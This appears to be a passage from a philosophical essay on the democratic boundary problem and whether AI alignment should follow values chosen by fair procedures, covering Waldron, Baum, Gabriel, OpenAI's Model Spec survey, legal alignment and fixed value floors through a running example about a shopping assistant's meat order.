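Waldron appeals to something like the first principle when he quotes a Latin maxim meaning roughly that all should decide what touches all. Robert Goodin defended a very broad version of it in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. Which people a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, and that depends partly on who votes. If the citizens exempt the minority, the farmers abroad keep their customer, but if they refuse, the farmers may lose him. Yet the list of voters has to be drawn up before anyone knows the result. Goodin therefore thought the principle should cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since a state could decide almost anything, he concluded that almost everyone in the world would have a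 claim to vote on its decisions. Where that is impracticable, the same concern for interests supports limiting what a state may do to outsiders.

Some critics think this conclusion refutes the principle, but one can also read it as a fair description of how much power states have over foreigners. A more serious difficulty for defenders of equal votes is that interests differ in size. The butcher could lose his livelihood, while a vegetarian in another town may care only mildly about the result. If a stake in the decision entitles people to a say, a larger stake would seem to entitle them to a larger say. The principle might therefore give the butcher ten votes to the vegetarian's one. It supports equal votes only if one adds the premise that everyone affected has equal standing.

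Cobbett's formula, the right to take part in making the laws one must obey, already contains the all-subjected principle. Women and the poor both had to obey British law, so the formula supported his main demand, votes for the poor, but also counted against his exclusion of women. It also seems to cover tourists and children, whom few people want to enfranchise. A defender can set a minimum length of residence and a minimum age, but then has to explain why obeying the law for a fortnight, or at the age of ten, doesn't count. Some philosophers also argue that a state subjects foreigners to its power by keeping them out at the border. By that reasoning, the all-subjected principle leads to a worldwide electorate too.

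Affinity avoids this, and it fits Waldron's view that a society should settle disputes about rights without a decree from a neighbouring government. But it is the most dangerous of the three for the butcher. His opponents could say that a community with different rules of slaughter does not fully share the national culture. They would then be using the difference that caused the dispute as a reason to exclude his people from the vote on it.

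David Miller thinks the debate has focused too narrowly on who should vote. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, he argues that this question has to be settled together with where a decision applies and which issues a group may decide. If each town made its own law on slaughter, the minority might control one town and keep its butchers there. A court or a national majority could not tell from the list of voters alone whether that was fair.

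Arrhenius rejects Whelan's conclusion by distinguishing two senses of democracy. Democracy as a decision method, such as majority voting, can't determine who should use it. But democracy may also be a moral ideal, for example about the fair distribution of power, and people can use that ideal to judge an electorate that nobody voted to create. This stops the regress, though people still have to defend the ideal on its merits.

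Equal standing can supply only part of that ideal. It requires that each person count as one, but it does not settle who belongs to the group. That takes a second premise, about interests, obedience or shared ties, and people dispute all of these, though much more in some cases than in others. Swiss women had interests at stake in federal law, had to obey it, and shared a nationality with the men, so all three principles favoured giving them the vote. The constitution of 1848 even allotted seats in the National Council by total population, so women counted towards the number of representatives whom men elected. Being unsure whether a farmer across the border should vote on the slaughter law is no reason to be unsure whether the women of Geneva should.

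Sometimes people can also act on a vote without deciding which electorate was the right one. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 won referendums in both Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic, so it had a majority both for unionists who recognised only the northern vote and for nationalists who wanted the whole island to decide. Arrhenius cites an estimate that 96 per cent of Catholics and 52 per cent of Protestants in Northern Ireland supported it. In Geneva, however, the women voted one way and the men the other, so people could not have settled whose answer should stand by counting the same ballots again.

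## Procedures as targets for AI

The developer of an AI system can face a choice like the slaughter vote. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant to order meat from an animal slaughtered without stunning, in a country where selling it is legal. The assistant could place the order, place it after telling the customer how the animal died, or refuse. People disagree about which it should do, and the developer has to build in some answer. A *procedural target* is a proposal that the system should follow whatever principles a specified fair process yields, whether or not the developer agrees with them.

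### Why aim at a procedure

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* gives two reasons against looking for the true moral theory and programming it into AI. The first is that no current theory is likely to contain the whole truth. The second is that someone who found the truth could not expect to convince everyone else, because reasonable people would still disagree about how to live. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it, and might lead to domination.

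Gabriel turns instead to political theories about what principles people could accept, based on the conviction that people are "free and equal". He considers three approaches. Developers could look for principles that people already support for different reasons, such as human rights. They could ask what principles people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could combine people's actual views, for example by a vote.

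Gabriel mentions several attractions of voting. It may produce better decisions, it expresses equality by giving each person one vote, and it can make principles binding because people have endorsed them. Citing Waldron, he adds that under majority voting more people tend to live under rules they support. This last point is about how many people get their way, whereas the right of rights gives a person a claim to a say even if she loses.

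So Gabriel openly includes equality among his premises. He also doesn't leave everything to the process, since he thinks developers may need to build in limits against oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them. He warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, which may contain serious errors.

Later work treats the problem as one of competing claims. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers what an assistant owes to its user, its developer and society, and suggests settling their claims by principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle?*, understand alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They object that familiar formulas, such as following human intentions or being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance for systems used in many settings.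 For example, helpfulness favours placing the meat order, but whether doing so is harmless depends on how much an animal's pain matters.

Treating claims fairly doesn't have to mean giving everyone an equal vote. The customer has more at stake in her dinner than a stranger does, so a fair judge might give her claim more weight. Defenders of procedural targets who want equal votes still have to argue for that equality.

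### What democratic alignment has to justify

Steingrüber and Baum compare democratic approaches, in which the people affected choose an AI system's rules, with epistocratic ones, in which moral theories or experts supply them. They separate this choice from the techniques developers use to build the rules in. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argued in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that three leading techniques lack political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it on a written list of principles. Steingrüber and Baum reply that each technique can serve either approach. For example, either a panel of philosophers or the public could write the list of principles.

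The case for the democratic approach starts from people's uncertainty about what is right, whether there are moral truths at all, and how anyone could know them. If somebody could prove that an assistant ought to refuse the meat order, the proof would justify the refusal. Since nobody can, Steingrüber and Baum say there is a "justificatory gap". Supporters of democratic alignment want to fill it with the political justification that the people who live with the rules had a say in them.

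Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument concerns coercion. An assistant that will not order meat gives the customer no command, but it may prevent her from buying any. The people who chose its rules would then be coercing her, with the software as their means. To turn this into an argument for democracy, supporters have to show four things:

1. An AI system's rules can coerce its users.
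2. Such coercion would be unjustified if nothing more could be said for it.
3. A democratic process can supply the missing justification.
4. An epistocratic approach can't prevent or justify the coercion in some other way.

Whether the rules coerce anyone depends on the alternatives. A customer who can easily use another assistant, or walk to the butcher's shop, is no more coerced than one who finds only vegan food at her local supermarket. If everybody had to shop through the same assistant, its refusal could be coercive.

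The second step reveals a tension. Supporters need general moral uncertainty, because otherwise somebody could justify the rules directly, but they also need the firm moral premise that coercion is wrong unless something justifies it. Steingrüber and Baum ask how people who are so unsure about morality can rely on that premise. They do not call this a contradiction, and they suggest in reply that uncertainty may be uneven. A person can be nearly certain that coercion needs a justification while having little idea whether slaughter without stunning is wrong.

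The bootstrapping problem arises at the third step. The gap remains unless supporters can justify the norms built into the process, such as free and equal votes or deliberation that includes everyone.

A supporter could give the same reply here, that people can be more certain of equal votes than of any view about slaughter. That may be true, but confidence about coercion does not establish it. Mill thought that coercion needed a justification and still wanted extra votes for the educated. The reply also supports principles unrelated to voting. Most people are probably at least as sure that an AI system should not help persecute a religious minority as that everybody should have one vote. If comparative certainty is enough to justify the procedure, it also justifies some limits on what the procedure may decide.

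Steingrüber and Baum add that people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to regulate an AI system effectively. Majority decision does not require agreement, but it again means coercing those who lose, and so depends more on the claim that an equal vote justifies coercing them.

At the fourth step, an epistocrat has two replies. The first is to keep several differently aligned systems available, so that nobody depends on one set of rules. The second is to use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, which weights an action's value under each moral theory by the probability of that theory. Suppose that refusing the order scores 0, and that placing it scores +10 if slaughter without stunning is acceptable and −40 if it is wrong. If the probability that it is acceptable is 0.7, placing the order scores 7 − 12 = −5, so the assistant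 should refuse. If the probability is 0.85, placing the order scores 8.5 − 6 = +2.5, so the assistant should place it.

The example also shows that the rule leaves somebody to choose the probabilities and scores. As Gabriel points out, people with different but reasonable degrees of confidence would still need convincing. Experts would also face a bootstrapping problem. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough by itself, and suggest combining expert judgement with public input and adding safeguards against AI monopolies.

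### Whose views, how measured, how combined

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes three choices that anyone designing such a process has to make: whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). Designers cannot leave these choices to the process, because it cannot start without them. The process might later revise them, but its original set-up would determine how. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with a vote by men.

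He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that the programmers of an AI "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". This principle applies equal standing to engineers, so it rules out a process in which the developer's staff have a thousand votes each. It leaves open who counts as "anyone else", which is the boundary problem again on a larger scale.

About a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen, and Baum notes that excluding them could bias the result. Future generations could vastly outnumber the living, but nobody can consult them. Animals have a stake in how people slaughter them, and Baum thinks robots that manage livestock might treat the animals better if they learned values from the animals as well as from people. He also considers giving standing to AI systems themselves. If every copy of a program had a vote, whoever made the most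 copies might control the result, so a rule that each counts as one also requires deciding what to count.

How people's values are measured can decide the outcome, though the choice looks more technical. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned her values from her driving would speed, while one that learned them from a questionnaire would save energy. A customer may say in a survey that all animals should be stunned before slaughter and then buy whatever is cheapest. Observing people's behaviour and asking them questions can give opposite answers about the same people, even if each method treats everybody alike.

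*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project in which thirty community organisations took part in making an image generator depict more inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority voting to turn judgements on several criteria into one preferred image per pair. Evaluators favoured the resulting model over the original more often than not, but many comparisons remained neutral. A neutral answer may mean that the images were equally good, that they were good in different ways, or that the question made no sense without knowing the place, and a majority vote on pairs cannot show which.

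Equal standing seems to apply most clearly to aggregation, where it requires counting each person once. With more than two options, though, counting each person once can lead to several different results. Suppose a hundred people rank the three ways of handling the meat order as follows.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Place the order | Explain, then place it | Refuse |
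| 35 | Explain, then place it | Refuse | Place the order |
| 25 | Refuse | Place the order | Explain, then place it |

Placing the order without comment beats explaining first by 65 to 35, explaining first beats refusing by 75 to 25, and refusing beats placing the order by 60 to 40. This is Condorcet's paradox, which Baum also discusses. If people vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the result even though every ballot has the same weight.

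A designer could also weight preferences by how strongly people hold them. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a muddled one among 60 per cent. If each member of the small group cares seven times as much, the totals are 70 and 60. This treats equal concerns equally, and the butcher's community might welcome it. But it gives some people more power than others, and rewards anyone who can exaggerate convincingly. Baum's later paper *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* warns that people could manipulate the outcome by changing who has standing, or even the make-up of society.

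Seth Baum concludes that a social process can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. He considers this a weakened justification, and thinks the three choices matter more than whether a designer uses such a process. But reducing imposition is still worth something, since designers who fix an AI system's values directly also decide whose interests count and how to answer the slaughter question. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that existing approaches to value alignment tend to combine people's views anyway, often implicitly. An explicit process at least lets people see the rule for combining views and object to it.

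### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic tried such a process in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About a thousand Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the company trained an experimental model on the result. This came fairly close to letting the public write the rules, though it excluded people outside the United States.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has asked people in more countries how its models should behave, which it sets out in a document called the Model Spec. In February 2025 it reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide. The company compared the respondents' views with the Spec, found that respondents largely agreed with it, and changed the Spec to address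 some of the disagreements.

Baum's three choices help in judging this exercise. On standing, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that respondents came from more than fifty countries of origin and varied in age, gender, education and use of AI. That range is broad for a survey of this size, but it means an average of only about twenty people per country. Some respondents may also live outside their country of origin, under different laws and customs.

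How answers are weighted matters for the same reason. If each answer counts once, all respondents are equal, but a country with forty respondents has twice the influence of a country with twenty, even if its population is smaller. Weighting countries by population would treat the people the survey is supposed to represent more equally. It would also give small countries very little influence, as equal standing implies.

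The survey asked people how models should behave and compared their answers with OpenAI's existing draft. The draft was therefore the default, and the public's views could change it only where the company noticed a disagreement and acted on it. LLMBase puts overall agreement at 80 per cent, but an overall rate can hide a minority's objection. If the butcher's community made up 30 of 1,000 respondents, and they all rejected a rule that everybody else accepted, agreement with the rule would be 97 per cent.

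The survey was a consultation rather than a vote, because OpenAI kept the final say. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the company turned disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred some, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also released the data so that outsiders could study the answers. OpenAI says that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but it chose the questions and decided which answers would change the document. Still, consulting people is better than guessing what they think, and the survey may well have improved the Spec.

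Some proposals from 2026 would take the decision away from companies. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI calls for community assemblies and global deliberation to have a central place in international AI governance. Both proposals mainly address how societies should govern AI rather than what one model should do with a meat order, but such an assembly could in principle consider either question.

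### How far Waldron's argument carries over

Waldron's argument applies where people need a common course of action, and they may not need one for shopping assistants. If the butcher's customers can use an assistant that places their orders, and their neighbours can use one that refuses, they can go on disagreeing, as people do about the Eucharist. Keeping several systems available is thus an alternative to voting as well as a safeguard against coercion.

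It will not always work, however. Gabriel doubts that people can divide up advanced AI so neatly, and compares it to the internet, whose basic protocols affect everybody despite local attempts to control it. Choice among products also gives no say to third parties, such as the people who breathe the exhaust when owners choose how fast their self-driving cars go. When many people have to live with the same system's behaviour, they are again in the circumstances of politics.

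Even then, a public-input exercise lacks much of what Waldron could assume. He wrote about citizens who already shared a state, voted repeatedly and could bind their officials. The table compares the slaughter vote, the OpenAI survey and a third option, building AI systems to follow enacted law.

| | The slaughter vote | OpenAI's 2025 survey | Following enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The citizens | Over 1,000 respondents | The voters of whichever country's law applies |
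| How the losers can reopen the question | Campaign for repeal | Hope that the company asks again or changes its mind | Campaign for repeal |
| Who has the final say | The citizens | OpenAI | Legislatures and courts, once someone has chosen the country |

The lack of an electorate is perhaps the least damaging of these gaps. A process could draw its members at random from everyone in the world, giving each person the same tiny chance of taking part. People would still dispute whether that was the right group, but they dispute the makeup of many electorates.

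The lack of a recurring vote is more serious. The butcher can campaign for repeal, but someone who answers a single survey has no later chance to win. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an evolving document and says the company is investing in public feedback, which leaves room for the company to reconsider, but only when it chooses to.

Participants' inability to bind anyone undermines the analogy most. Cobbett and Waldron defended a right to take part in *making* laws. Mushkani similarly distinguishes supplying data to a system from having "procedural standing", the ability to influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about it. Survey respondents supply data. By Waldron's reasoning, a company that consults the public and then decides well is like the Queen who picks the most democratic voting system. Even if the result is excellent, the people it affects have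 not exercised the right of rights.

A company could answer that it is not a government. A restaurant does not wrong its customers by writing its own menu, and perhaps a developer does not wrong its users by writing its own rules. This answer seems correct as long as people can easily go elsewhere. But it also means that the right of rights gives the company no reason to hold a survey, so the company cannot cite that right to explain what the survey achieves.

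Governments might find it hard to give participants binding power. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026), Kevin Frazier describes the documents that encode AI models' values as the point of highest leverage in alignment, but says that regulating their contents conflicts with the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. A law that forced an American company to adopt the results of a public vote could raise the same conflict, though a company could still commit itself to adopting them.

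*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including Gabriel, 2026) proposes using existing processes by designing AI systems to comply with legal rules made by legitimate institutions, even where those rules do not yet formally apply to AI. The paper presents this as a minimum that other approaches would supplement. Elections then supply the electorate, the repeated votes and the binding decisions. For example, an assistant would help people order meat from animals slaughtered without stunning where the law allowed its sale, and would stop if voters banned the sale.

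Waldron's argument applies most directly to this procedural target, but only where the law comes from something like equal votes. Kolt and colleagues base the legitimacy of law mainly on transparent and accountable processes in democracies. Their reasons would not support following a dictator's decrees, or federal laws on women's rights that Swiss men passed before 1971. Someone also has to choose which country's law the AI should follow. Options include the countries where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer is based, and where the people it affects live. If a customer, a butcher and a server were each in a different country, a single meat order could involve laws made by three electorates.

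### Fixed floors

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that some values should not depend on any process. They propose a floor for every AI system. Each system would aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Within those limits, systems could adapt to local customs and legitimate differences in values.

Kazeev and Phan object to procedural targets because a fair process among people with bad values may endorse those values. They cite an estimate that roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment, and in some countries most people do. If an AI system took its principles from a vote there, it might recommend hitting children. They reply to the democratic objection that the legitimacy of a process is separate from the quality of its results. Waldron would agree with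 this distinction but add that the people who vote for physical punishment think their own values are better, so somebody still has to decide between the competing views.

Critics also say that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but argue that each part has a benchmark outside popular opinion. Facts can show that a statement is inaccurate, and a system's own internal probabilities can show that it is misleading people. Views on matters like gender roles, they say, have no such benchmark, and developers could find them only by combining people's opinions.

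This makes the floor easier to apply but removes some of the protection it is supposed to give. Kazeev and Phan want the floor to stop AI systems from endorsing caste segregation. But if equality has no external benchmark, it is unclear which part of the floor would stop them where segregation was legal. An accurate, honest and lawful assistant could have helped the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden keep women out of the Landsgemeinde in 1989. To rule that out, the floor would need a principle of equality, which people dispute just as they dispute equal votes.

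The floor also doesn't settle whether an assistant should place the meat order. The assistant could place it, with or without an explanation, and remain accurate, honest and lawful. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as a fallback, which favours placing the order. But they also say that when people contest a user's goal, choosing among goals is a legitimate trade-off between values. A developer who accepted their floor would still need a way to make that choice.

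So a floor can be combined with a procedure, and the reply that moral uncertainty is uneven supports doing so. People can exempt from the vote the principles they are most certain of, such as that an AI system should not fabricate evidence, and vote on the rest. The drawback is that someone has to decide which principles to exempt. Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of the floor with reasons and let the communities it affects challenge it, which is itself a modest procedure.

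### What agreement would not fix

Even a process that everyone accepted could produce a badly behaved AI system. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses an idea from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. A landlord who hires a letting agent, for example, may give poor instructions or be unable to check the agent's work. LaCroix identifies three sources of misalignment between people and AI systems. The objective built into a system may fail to capture what people wanted, people may be unable to see or check what the system does, or the system may serve some people at the expense of others. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others.

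A fair vote mainly addresses conflict between people. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI shopping assistant should respect religious dietary rules. The developer might train it to look for certain words on labels, and it would then order the wrong meat whenever a seller used different words. Or it might work well in tests but fail in a language that nobody on the developer's staff reads. More voting on the principle would not correct either fault.

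Developers can also misstate a fixed set of values or fail to monitor them, so this is no reason to prefer fixed values. It is another reason for the process to continue after the first decision. The butcher's customers are likely to notice the wrong meat before the developer does, and they need a way to get the mistake corrected. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a continuing task for institutions, which must decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

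### What a defender concedes

A defender who invokes the right of rights concedes the weak form of the presupposition objection, that every fair procedure rests on some value. The right is a moral claim that people are entitled to a say, and it can enter the argument before anyone has proposed a vote. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) argues that people should view AI as the outcome of political processes, and defines the political as a contest between human wills "each of which ought to be respected".

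The defender should also concede the middle form, that people dispute this value. Equal votes have thoughtful opponents, and on a worldwide scale people would also dispute who should have a vote, although someone could invoke the right and still deny that anyone reasonably disputes the value. Once the defender concedes this, nobody can recommend a procedural target as a way to avoid moral choices. A developer who adopts one takes a side on who should have power over the system, though perhaps not on slaughter.

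Neither concession implies the strong form, that a procedure has no more authority than a direct appeal to the correct values. A developer who is right about slaughter still needs a principle about who may decide. Steingrüber and Baum show that supporters of democratic alignment need to argue for their principle, but experts need to argue for theirs too.

This defence applies only to processes that give people the power to decide. People can appeal to the right of rights to defend a process that binds the developer, counts participants equally and lets them return to the question, but not to defend a survey that the company may set aside, however fair its sample. Such a survey can still be worth holding because it may gather information, expose mistakes or make the company's choices easier to criticise, but whether these reasons hold depends on the survey's results.
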